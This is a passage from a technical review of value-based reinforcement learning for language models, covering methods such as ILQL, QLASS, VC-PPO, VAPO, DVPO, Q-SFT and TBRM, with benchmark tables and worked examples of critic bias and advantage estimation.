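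They also adapted Ψ-learning, the rule behind one of the KL-control chatbots. It scored −10.05, only slightly better than the behaviour model, and often produced incomprehensible text. They say more careful tuning might have helped.

The comparison most relevant to freezing the language model keeps ILQL's values and changes only how they are used. The researchers trained a new policy on the recordings, weighting each token by exp(β · advantage), instead of reweighting the behaviour model.

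| β | Reweighted frozen model | Newly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6.65 | −5.96 |
| 8 | −5.92 | −11.75 |
| 16 | −5.69 | −12.11 |

The trained policy was better at β = 4 but fell below the behaviour model at higher weights. Snell and colleagues think a few tokens with very large weights made the training unstable. Reweighting a frozen model involves no further training, so a bad choice of β can be corrected by generating again with a different value.

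### Ranking whole replies

Choosing among sampled replies worked, although choosing among sampled tokens had failed in DBCQ. Snell and colleagues had the behaviour model generate 4, 8 or 16 complete questions and kept the one with the highest value. The values were trained at the level of whole questions, without the conservative term. The yes/no score rose from −7.08 with 4 candidates to −6.04 with 8 and −5.89 with 16. The method took 22 seconds per conversation, compared with 5 for ordinary ILQL.

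The difference from DBCQ may come partly from the data. The behaviour model was trained on the same conversations as the value estimates, so its questions probably resembled recorded ones. Choosing among whole replies is also safer regardless of the data, because if the value estimates were pure noise, choosing among 16 different replies would still return an ordinary sample from the language model. Choosing among sampled tokens lets noise favor rare ones, as in the DBCQ example.

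*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) also found ILQL more effective for ranking replies than for writing them. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues trained a base model on customer-service and ticket-booking conversations, had it generate replies, and trained the values on those replies. A reply earned 1 if its BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was at least 0.6 against the human agent's reply, and 0 otherwise. Each method then ranked replies from the base model.

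| Method used for ranking | ABCD (customer service) | TaskMaster-3 (film tickets) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's own likelihood | 0.251 | 0.388 |
| Fine-tuning on successful replies | 0.266 | 0.426 |
| Decision transformer | 0.257 | 0.442 |
| ILQL | 0.285 | 0.439 |

A decision transformer is a language model that learns to write replies for a given level of reward and is then asked for the highest level. ILQL did clearly better than the decision transformer on customer service, but slightly worse on film tickets.

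Sodhi and colleagues trained their value network on replies from the same model whose replies it later ranked, unlike in DBCQ. They did not test a value network trained on other text, so their results can't show how much the matching training data helped. The other methods were also trained on the base model's replies, and on the film-ticket task they did about as well without a value network.

### Restricting the maximum to a model's proposals

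Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text-based games in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*. Here an action is a short command, such as "go to drawer 1", and each state allows at most about 50. A frozen language model, usually Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, writes five proposals, and a simple program maps each to a legal command. A small network on top of another frozen model, BERT, estimates the value of each command.

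Their offline method, CQL-Prior, trains with a Q-learning target whose maximum runs only over the proposals for the next state, and a conservative term that lowers only the values of proposals for the current state. When playing, the agent draws five new proposals and picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature).

Yan and colleagues prove that, as the number of proposals grows, this rule approaches the prior multiplied by exp(Q/temperature), the same form as in ILQL. The rule is much safer with few proposals. An action with a prior probability of 0.01 appears among five proposals only 4.9% of the time, so the agent can't choose it more often than that, however inflated its value. With 100 proposals, the limit is 63%.

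The table shows average rewards after training on recorded games. In ALFWorld, the agent finds and moves household objects and receives a reward of 1 for success. In Overcooked, it prepares a salad, with small extra rewards for steps along the way.

| Method | ALFWorld | Overcooked, about 1,000 steps of data |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, all actions | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning, all actions | 0.03 | 0.32 |
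| Imitation | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Q-learning, proposals only | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| CQL-Prior | 0.80 | 1.01 |

The frozen model alone scored 0.19 in ALFWorld. Q-learning restricted to the model's proposals is similar in design to DBCQ, but here it did better than the model alone. One plausible reason is that there were fewer actions to choose from. Proposals for a household task often repeat the same few commands, and mapping them to legal commands removes the nonsensical ones.

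CQL-Prior's values were trained only partly on the commands they were used to rank. The researchers classify all 6,572 recorded steps for ALFWorld as good examples, so the data don't include what follows a bad proposal. But the conservative term lowers the values of proposals relative to the recorded command. Some of CQL-Prior's success may therefore come from recognizing commands like the recorded ones, which would be closer to imitation than to predicting reward. The rise from 0.49 to 0.80 when the researchers added the conservative term fits this explanation.

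Yan and colleagues found that a value network trained with Qwen's proposals also worked, unchanged, with proposals from Meta's LLaMa-3 8B.

| Proposals per step | Qwen-1.5 7B | LLaMa-3 8B | Qwen-1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The value network can evidently rank one model's proposals after being trained on another's. However, both models' outputs end up as commands from the same short list, so the network was still ranking actions like those in its training data. In free dialogue, a different model could propose sentences unlike any in that data.

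Performance mostly rose and then fell as the number of proposals grew. Yan and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from actions the value network never saw in training, as Ghasemipour and colleagues suspected for EMaQ. The evaluation covers only a few dozen tasks, so small differences between neighboring settings mean little.

### Values from the agent's own search

*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains values on the outcomes of the model's own actions. The researchers first fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert examples of shopping on a website, doing science experiments in a simulated laboratory and completing household tasks in ALFWorld. This agent then attempted training tasks several times, branching off at different steps. The attempts at one task form a tree, with the final rewards at the ends of its branches.

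The value of a step is its immediate reward plus γ times the highest value among the next steps in the tree. Suppose three continuations end with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. With γ = 1, the step before them gets a value of 1, which is what an agent would earn if it always found the best of the three. Averaging would give 0.33, the expected reward if the agent chose among them at random.

This calculation uses only the actions the agent took and the rewards that followed. A separate network, also starting from a fine-tuned language model, is then trained by regression to predict the resulting values. The network's errors never enter its training targets, so they can't spread through bootstrapping. On a new task, the agent samples several actions at each step and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

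| Method | Web shopping | Science, new tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six complete attempts | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

Choosing the best of six complete attempts is a strong baseline for QLASS because it used the true reward to choose. QLASS could generate a similar amount of text but had no access to the reward. Choosing among finished attempts helps only if one of them succeeded, whereas choosing at every step can keep an attempt from going wrong.

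Selection helped most when the agent was weak. When the agent was fine-tuned on 1,000 expert examples of web shopping instead of 1,938, its score fell to 21.7, but QLASS still reached 67.3. The weak agent must often have proposed good actions without choosing them.

QLASS meets the condition that DBCQ did not, since its values come from the agent whose actions they rank. The match is incomplete because, to save computation, Lin and colleagues let the trees branch only in roughly the first three to five steps, while the expert examples average 10 steps in ALFWorld and 14 in the science tasks. For later steps, the network often has to compare alternatives after training on only one continuation.

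Lin and colleagues compared three ways of calculating values from the same trees: taking the maximum, taking the average, and copying the final reward to every step. They then trained new agents on the data that each kind of value helped to generate, and the maximum gave the best agents. All three kinds of value came from the same agent's attempts, so the experiment supports using the maximum but doesn't show how much QLASS gains from ranking its own agent's actions. Training the value network on the same amount of data from another agent's attempts would help to answer that.

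## Critics in PPO training for long reasoning

Most of the methods described so far use value estimates to help choose tokens, commands or replies when the model writes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training language models, uses them only during training. The policy writes by sampling from its own probabilities, and estimates from a separate value model, the critic, affect which sampled tokens become more likely. A wrong estimate therefore affects replies only indirectly, by changing the policy in a way that can make later replies worse.

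### From value estimates to advantages

PPO works in rounds. The policy writes a batch of replies, each reply earns a reward, and the trainer computes an advantage for every token, an estimate of how much better things went than expected at that point. Tokens with a positive advantage then become more likely, and tokens with a negative one less likely. For each token, PPO maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

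where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, making a token with a positive advantage more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain in that round. The clip limits the change in each round but not the total distance from the prior, because the next round starts from the new policy.

The critic estimates V for every partial reply. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) turns these estimates into advantages:

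δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

This version leaves out the discount, which researchers usually set to 1 for language models. If λ = 1, the estimates for later states cancel, and A_t is the final reward minus V(s_t). If λ = 0, the only later estimate that counts is the critic's estimate for the next state. A lower λ reduces noise but relies more on the critic. At the common default of λ = 0.95, the change in value 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6%.

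The effect of a critic's error depends on λ. With λ = 1, an error in V(s_t) shifts the advantages of all possible next tokens by the same amount. This adds noise but no bias, since the tokens' probabilities must sum to 1 and can't all rise together. With λ below 1, the advantage also contains value estimates for later states. Those states depend on which token the policy chose, so errors in their estimates can systematically favor one token over another.

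### How a reward model shortened the answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied a failure of this kind. "Long-CoT" stands for long chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They trained Qwen2.5 32B, an open language model, on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. As is common, they set λ to 0.95 and started the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score finished replies.

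Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter. The checking program scored only the final answer, so it was unlikely to reward shorter responses. The researchers therefore examined the advantages and found that they were higher for tokens nearer the start of the response.

A reward model learns to score a reply only at its last token. No training target determines its scores for partial replies, and these tended to be lower the more of the reply was missing. With such a model as the critic, the estimates rise as a reply gets longer, even if the chance of a correct answer stays the same. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, so the true value is 0 throughout, but the estimates rise from −0.8 to 0 over four tokens. With λ = 0.95, the average advantages are:

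| Token | Estimate before the token | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

With a correct critic, all four would be 0.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to these inflated early advantages but don't explain in detail how one leads to the other. The GAE formula suggests a mechanism. Suppose the policy can either answer now or reason for another 1,000 tokens, with an average reward of 0 either way. The critic's estimate is −0.8 now and would rise evenly to 0 during the reasoning. If the policy answers now, the real reward replaces the estimate immediately, and the advantage is 0.8. If it continues, the estimate rises by only 0.0008 per token, and GAE with λ = 0.95 adds up about 20 tokens' worth of that increase, giving an advantage of 0.016.

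Training then strongly favors answering immediately, although the two choices are equally good. It would still favor immediate answers if they earned −0.5 on average, because their advantage would be 0.3. If the choices were equally good and λ were 1, both would have an advantage of 0.8. On this account, the collapse requires both a critic that undervalues partial replies and a λ below 1.

The critic's value estimates were wrong before the policy had changed at all. This is a form of extrapolation error, because the reward model had never learned to score partial replies. The bad estimates then caused the policy to drift from the prior, the reverse of the causal order Jaques and colleagues had proposed for their chatbots. Yuan and colleagues had also switched off the KL penalty, so the reward had no term to keep the policy close to the prior.

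### Training the critic before the policy

The remedy, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has two parts. The first is value pretraining, in which a fixed policy generates replies and the critic trains on the final rewards until its loss settles. PPO starts updating the policy only after this step. With value pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed in length.

The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as the estimates moving into the right range, and the slow stage as the critic learning which tokens help. The slow stage seems to matter, since after 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps and 30.1% with one pretrained for 100. With 150 steps of pretraining, accuracy was 25.1%, and the researchers suspect overfitting caused the lower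 result.

The second part uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its target is the actual final reward. With λ = 0.95, the reward would hardly affect the critic's targets near the start of a long answer, and those targets would depend mostly on the critic's own estimates. The policy's advantages still use λ = 0.95 to reduce noise.

The table shows results with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. GRPO is a method with no critic.

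| Method | AIME, single attempt | AIME, at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| VC-PPO with a shared λ | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 76.6% |

The paper's summary reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher score comes from a run with twice the token limit, and the results table lists it as 48.8. With the token limit held constant, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9. With the doubled limit, GRPO scored 38.9% on single attempts. VC-PPO's lead was largely confined to mathematics, the subject of most of the training data. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 49.4%.

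It is unclear what the shared-λ row tests. A separate experiment varied the policy's λ and kept the critic's at 1:

| Policy's λ | AIME, single attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The run with λ = 1 for both networks matches the shared-λ row on three of the four reported measures, so the two rows may describe the same run. If so, the shared-λ result shows that the policy benefits from a λ slightly below 1, but not that the critic needs λ = 1.

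Yuan and colleagues also argue that using any value function in the policy's advantages adds no bias. Their derivation shows this only for V(s_t), which is the same for every possible next token. When λ is below 1, the formula also includes the estimates for later states, and these can add bias, as they did with the critic that started as a reward model.

### Which parts of the remedy mattered

The VC-PPO ablations don't include a version without value pretraining. Yue, Yuan and colleagues tested one a month later in *VAPO* (2025). Their method combines both parts of VC-PPO with five other changes to PPO. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model and removed one change at a time. The scores are average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts.

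| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| without a λ that depends on answer length | 45 |
| without a higher upper limit on the clip | 46 |
| without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| without repeated sampling of each problem | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

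Removing value pretraining caused the largest drop, 49 points, and brought back the collapse seen with ordinary PPO. The drops from removing each of the seven changes add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend on one another and the 49 points can't be credited to value pretraining alone.

The length-dependent setting is λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l), where l is the number of tokens in the answer. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the advantage always covers about 5% of the answer. A fixed λ of 0.95 would cover about 20 tokens at either length. The 15-point gain fits the calculation above, in which longer reasoning gets too little credit because λ is too low for a long answer.

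Yue and colleagues also mention Open-Reasoner-Zero, a PPO system that uses full observed returns instead of GAE, equivalent to setting λ = 1. They describe its performance as comparable to that of methods without a critic. PPO can evidently train models for long reasoning without the full VC-PPO method if the advantages don't rely on value estimates for later states.

VAPO scored 60 points, compared with 50 for DAPO, a method with no critic. Three VAPO runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The critic doesn't account for the whole lead, because VAPO also trains to imitate its own correct answers, which alone added about 6 points.

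### A critic frozen for the whole run

Value pretraining makes the critic accurate for the initial policy, but the policy changes during training. VC-PPO and VAPO therefore keep training the critic alongside the policy. In their basic PPO setup, Yue and colleagues gave the critic twice the policy's learning rate so that the critic could keep up with these changes.

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proposes keeping the critic fixed during PPO. Its method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), first trains a "global value model" on UltraFeedback, a collection of scored replies from several language models. The model learns an action value for every token by bootstrapping. DVPO then freezes the model and runs PPO with the model's action values as the advantages. It doesn't subtract a state value, and leaving this out adds noise but no bias, for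 the reason given earlier.

The researchers tested DVPO on chat rather than long reasoning. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a reference model's. The first policy in the table is a base model the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

| Policy | Benchmark | Before | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
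| | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 42.6 |

DVPO had the highest score in every row, though its lead over PPO was tiny with the first policy. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each DVPO training step took 48 seconds and used 60 GB of memory per graphics card, compared with 70 seconds and 79 GB for PPO. DVPO also reached its peak reward sooner, after about 800 steps compared with about 1,250 for PPO.

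Huang and colleagues compared a pretrained, frozen critic with one that learned alongside the policy. Because the critics differed in both pretraining and updating, the results don't show that freezing a critic is better than updating it. Testing a critic that is pretrained and then updated, as in VC-PPO, would separate the two effects, but they did not do this.

### Should policy mismatch harm DVPO?

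Huang and colleagues justify the frozen model partly by arguing that a reply's reward doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. That is true of a finished reply, but the value of a partial reply depends on which policy completes it, as in the earlier example of the half-written proof.

The frozen model's values reflect how the models in UltraFeedback would have continued. Training on these values therefore favors tokens from which those models would have continued well. Single-step RL, which Snell and colleagues use for comparison, has the same limitation.

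One possible solution is to give the value model information about the current policy. Huang and colleagues define their action value with an extra input of this kind, a sample of the policy's answers to other questions. But the training examples they describe contain only a prompt, a reply and a reward, and they later call the model "policy-agnostic". If the extra input is absent in practice, the frozen model's estimates cannot account for improvements in the policy.

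Even so, mismatch may have done little harm in these experiments, because in a chat reply of at most 1,024 tokens, a helpful opening is probably helpful whichever model continues it. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 also kept the policy close to its starting point. Reasoning training often has neither short replies nor a KL penalty. During VAPO's training, accuracy rose to 60% and answers grew much longer, so value estimates from the start of training would have become badly outdated.

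An ablation on Llama 3 8B Instruct provides a weak test. Cutting the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01 should let the policy move further from the models that supplied the data. After the cut, Arena-Hard fell from 39.2 to 37.5 and AlpacaEval 2 from 42.6 to 41.7, but MT-Bench, which is scored from 0 to 10, rose from 7.72 to 8.50. These mixed results don't clearly show harm, but the researchers don't report how far the policy moved in each run.

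They also compared the frozen model with PPO's critic at the end of training by checking how often each gave the better of two replies a higher value. For Llama 3 8B, the frozen model did so 68.1% of the time and PPO's critic 60.6%. On prompts from another dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. This test measures how well a model ranks finished replies by other writers. It doesn't measure how well the model predicts the current policy's reward from a partial reply, which is what a critic does in PPO.

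A published example raises doubts about the values for individual tokens. Two replies to the same question both begin "Beijing is". The value after "Beijing" should be the same in both, since the text so far is identical, but the model gives −0.08 in one and 0.18 in the other. The correct reply continues "not an island", and its value drops from 0.21 after "not" to −0.46 after "an", although "an" is an obvious next word. The example may omit earlier text that differed between the replies, which could explain the first discrepancy. If it doesn't, the estimates are very noisy, and the benchmark gains must come from the estimates being right on average.

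Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail if conditions change greatly during training, and suggest periodically refreshing the value model with new preference data.

### Pretrained Q-functions for robots

Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) examined the mismatch more directly in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, though in continuous control rather than language. They started with a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning on six tasks, such as placing a can in a bin. They either pretrained the Q-function on the demonstrations or started it from random weights. Pretraining the Q-function gave little or no lasting benefit and slowed learning on several tasks.

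Their explanation is that pretraining teaches the values of the original policy, while reinforcement learning needs those of the improved one. To test it, they trained an original policy to nearly 100% success and its Q-function to convergence. They then measured how often that Q-function preferred an action from a fully trained reinforcement-learning policy to one from the original policy, and compared this rate with that of the Q-functions of fully trained agents. The rates differed but were quite close.

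This closeness makes mismatch a less convincing explanation for the lack of benefit. The same paper suggests another cause: a single policy's actions in a given state are nearly identical, so a Q-function trained on them learns how good the state is but not how the actions compare. This is a gap in the data, so it resembles extrapolation error more than policy mismatch.

Their remedy also addresses the gap in the data. They train several policies on the same demonstrations, record each one acting, and start reinforcement learning with the pooled recordings. On average, performance was 1.26 times that of ordinary Q-function pretraining, and it generally rose with the number of policies even though the total data stayed the same.

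The finding doesn't contradict VC-PPO. Yuan and colleagues compared a pretrained critic with one initialized from a reward model, which was biased toward short answers. Random weights have no such consistent bias. The Q-function in the robot experiments is also used to pick the best of several sampled actions, much as in BCQ, so it has to rank actions correctly, whereas a PPO critic with λ = 1 only has to supply a baseline.

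### A frozen model that reads recent results

*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the value model frozen but gives it current information about the policy. The model takes as input 256 recent problems and the policy's result on each, then predicts the policy's average reward on a new problem. As the policy improves, these results change, so the prediction can change without any update to the model's weights. The model gives one estimate per problem, not one per token, so all tokens in an answer share a baseline.

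The method then checks the prediction against a few real attempts. With rewards of 1 and −1, let V be the prediction and m the average reward over k attempts. The baseline is

w · m + (1 − w) · V, where w = D/(D + 1/k) and D = max( 0, (m − V)² − 1/k )

Suppose V is 0.2, which corresponds to a 60% success rate, and the policy makes four attempts. If three succeed, m is 0.5. The squared difference between m and V is 0.09, which is below 1/k = 0.25, so D is 0 and the baseline stays at 0.2. If all four fail, m is −1, w is 0.83, and the baseline falls to −0.79. The method also samples more attempts in that case, up to 16.

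This check can detect a wrong estimate whether the cause is policy mismatch or extrapolation error. But it is coarse, because with four attempts the prediction keeps its full weight unless it differs from the observed success rate by more than 25 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with this method on mathematics and report gains of more than 10% over GRPO and DAPO on some benchmarks. With fixed groups of four or eight attempts and no extra ones, the method also beat GRPO with 16. Training failed to converge with one or two attempts because random variation made the method reject good predictions too often.

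The experiment provides little evidence of how well the frozen model evaluates an unfamiliar policy, because its training data probably covered policies much like the ones it had to evaluate. That data contained results from many stages of GRPO training, including results from Qwen3-4B-Instruct itself.

### Small critics that keep training

Freezing the critic saves computation. A smaller critic also saves some, and it can still adapt as the policy changes. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could help train a policy with 8 billion, though less well than a full-sized critic. A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters failed to guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, but one with 4 billion succeeded.

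In these experiments, even a small critic without value pretraining improved the policy, so skipping that step does not always cause the collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw with ordinary PPO. Liu and colleagues may have avoided the collapse because they started their critics from base language models rather than reward models.

Adding a second small critic and averaging the estimates barely helped at first, because both critics started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same data, so they gave nearly identical values. Jaques and colleagues had anticipated this problem for Q-networks in 2019. Liu and colleagues solved it by having the policy generate several answers to each problem and training each critic on a different half of them. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics trained this way could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy, which a single critic of that size could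 not do.

The method also uses the difference between the two estimates. It ignores the advantages at the 20% of positions where the critics agree most, on the grounds that little is left to learn there. PPO often adds an entropy bonus to keep the policy varied, and the method withholds this bonus at the 20% of positions where the critics disagree most. Many of the tokens there are adverbs and interjections with no bearing on the solution.

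The 14-billion-parameter policy scored about 3 points higher when trained with two 4-billion-parameter critics than with GRPO, on average across four mathematics benchmarks. Compared with a full-sized critic, the small ones cut peak memory by about 20% but shortened training steps of roughly 800 seconds by only about 20 seconds. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, so it remains unclear whether small critics work for much longer reasoning.

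Liu and colleagues also tried taking the lower of the two estimates, as clipped double Q-learning does, but averaging them worked better. They conclude that overestimation is not the main problem for critics in language-model training. A likely reason is that a PPO critic learns from text the policy wrote, and its target doesn't take a maximum over tokens, which would favor estimates that are too high.

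## Language models whose logits serve as action values

The critic is usually a separate network from the policy, so it has to be trained to track the policy as it changes. Some methods avoid this by using one language model as both policy and Q-function. The 2019 chatbots came close to this design, but Q-learning overwrote the pretrained logits in their Q-networks with expected rewards. Later methods change the training target so that the same outputs can represent both likelihood and value.

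### Q-learning as weighted supervised training

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) suggest that Q-learning has worked poorly on large language models partly because it usually needs a new value head. The head uses the pretrained network's internal representations but discards its next-token probabilities. Q-SFT instead stores action values in those probabilities, so it needs no new head.

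Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of each recorded token a. Q-SFT gives that token a weight y between 0 and 1 and spreads the remaining weight over the other N − 1 tokens in the vocabulary:

loss = −y · ln q(a) − Σ (1 − y)/(N − 1) · ln q(a′)

Here q is the probability from the network in training. The weight is a Q-learning target:

y = r + γ · max( q⁻(a′) / p(a′) )

The maximum is over next tokens, q⁻ comes from a target network, and p is a behaviour model fitted to the recordings. The method assumes that the total reward never exceeds 1.

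With a large vocabulary, the loss is lowest when q(a) is about p(a) times the action value, so dividing q by p recovers the value. Suppose the recordings continue a text with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and their action values are 0.5 and 1. Training brings q to 0.45 for A and 0.10 for B, and spreads the other 0.45 over the rest of the vocabulary. The ratios q/p are then 0.5 for A and 1 for B, equal to their action values.

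The ratio is less reliable for rare tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000, each of the other tokens receives a probability of about 0.000009. If the behaviour model gives one of them a probability of 0.000001, its ratio is 9, nine times the largest possible reward, and the maximum would fall on that token. Hong and colleagues prove a lower bound on q, which implies that the ratio is never below the true value, so any error is an overestimate. An implementation would probably have to cap the ratio or take the maximum only over tokens with high probability under the behaviour model.

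When generating text, the model samples tokens in proportion to p(a) · exp( β · q(a) ). This resembles ILQL's rule, but because q lies between 0 and 1, it can increase one token's weight relative to another's by at most a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, so a rare token with an inflated value remains unlikely. But q also includes the token's frequency. In the example, the rule raises A's probability from 90% to 93%, although B is worth twice as much. Using the true action values instead of q would lower it to about 85%.

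The table compares Q-SFT with other methods. In Twenty Questions, the model loses a point for each question that is not a correct guess. The ALFWorld row averages the success rates for six types of household task. The last column shows results for a larger OpenAI model that received only a prompt.

| Task | SFT | ILQL | Q-SFT | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
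| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 |
| ALFWorld | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% |

The chess and Wordle models started from random weights, so those rows don't test whether Q-SFT preserves pretraining. Q-SFT did better than ILQL on both tasks that used pretrained models. In a further test on Twenty Questions with a tenth of the data, its lead over ILQL grew with the size of the pretrained model. This fits the claim that a new head wastes what the model learned in pretraining, but ILQL also differs from Q-SFT in other ways. A version of Q-SFT with a new head would have tested the claim directly. A supervised model sampled at a lower temperature would also have been a useful comparison, since Q-SFT's rule for picking tokens partly strengthens the preference for common ones.

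### What pretrained logits are values of

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in *Generalist Reward Models*, that a pretrained model's logits already are soft Q-values. These are the action values used in Ψ-learning, where a log-sum-exp over next tokens replaces the maximum. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on this result in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* and describe pretrained logits as a well-initialized Q-function that pretraining already provides.

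The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behavior and looks for values that explain it. *LC-ERD* (2026) sets out a version. Suppose the expert picks each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value. The values that best explain the recorded text are then those that make it most likely, and next-token prediction already searches for logits that do this. One can also work backwards from the logits to a reward for each token:

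r(s, a) = logit(s, a) − ln Σ exp( logit(s′, a′) )

Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations and that each token leads to exactly one next state.

The second assumption holds when a model writes a single reply. The first gives the result its meaning, because the formula can take any logits, even those of an untrained network, and produce a reward under which they are the correct soft Q-values. The useful question is therefore what the endogenous reward measures.

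Summing the endogenous reward over a reply gives the reply's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so ranking replies to the same prompt by endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by probability. Pretrained logits are correct values for writing likely text, but that doesn't make them good estimates of whether a proof will be correct or a program will pass its tests.

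The endogenous reward doesn't determine the logits' arbitrary level either. Adding 10 to every logit after "good" lowers the reward for "good" by 10 and raises the reward for "morning" by 10, so the total for "good morning" doesn't change. *LC-ERD* concludes that the logits are identical to the soft Q-values. Wang and colleagues state more carefully that this holds up to a state-dependent transformation.

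### How KL-regularised Q-learning relates to PPO

Brown and colleagues avoid the problem of the level by learning it separately. Their method, KLQ, adds a head to the policy network to estimate V(s), and defines the action value as τ · ln( π(a)/p(a) ) + V(s). It trains this action value towards the observed returns with a squared-error loss. KLQ needs no separate policy loss because the action value contains π, so training the action value also trains the policy.

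They show that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO. Suppose that each round moves the action values only a fraction α of the way from their old estimates to the new returns. If the network fits these targets exactly, the resulting policy is the one that maximizes

average advantage − b · KL(π ‖ π_old) − τ · KL(π ‖ p), where b = τ · (1 − α)/α

The second term penalizes distance from the previous round's policy. Its coefficient b equals τ when α = 0.5 and 9τ when α = 0.1, so smaller steps in the action values correspond to a stronger penalty on changing the policy. KLQ's experiments used α = 1, which makes b zero and leaves only the penalty for moving away from the prior.

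The match is with a variant of PPO that penalizes divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping, and even that variant usually measures the divergence in the opposite direction. The match also assumes that each round fits its targets exactly, which a few gradient steps only approximate.

Brown and colleagues tested KLQ on a model with 1 billion parameters, which summarized Reddit posts and replied to users. KLQ and PPO did about equally well on reward minus the KL penalty and used the same amount of compute per update. When a language model judged the texts, it chose KLQ's more often than PPO's.

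### One equation for a whole reply

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) needs neither a critic nor a value head. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use the raw logits as action values and define V(s) as the log-sum-exp of the logits at s. For each token, the logits should satisfy

logit(s, a) = r/β + ln p(a) + V(s′)

This is the Ψ-learning rule from the melody experiments with the discount removed, and β is the constant called c there. A large β keeps the policy close to the prior, whereas in ILQL and Q-SFT a large β moves the policy away from it.

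Dividing the reward by β also solves the problem of scale. With β = 0.002, a reward of 1 becomes 500, so the reward doesn't shrink the differences between logits as it did in the chatbots. The target includes the prior's log-probabilities too.

Because the reward arrives only at the last token, TBRM adds up the errors along the whole reply and squares the sum. Each logit equals V(s) + ln π(a), so V at every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The loss for one reply is

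( V(s₁) + ln π(reply) − ln p(reply) − r/β )²

where s₁ is the prompt. The only remaining V is the one at the prompt. After the first token, adding 10 to every logit at some state would change neither the loss nor the policy. TBRM therefore trains the logits at those states as relative action values, with no fixed level.
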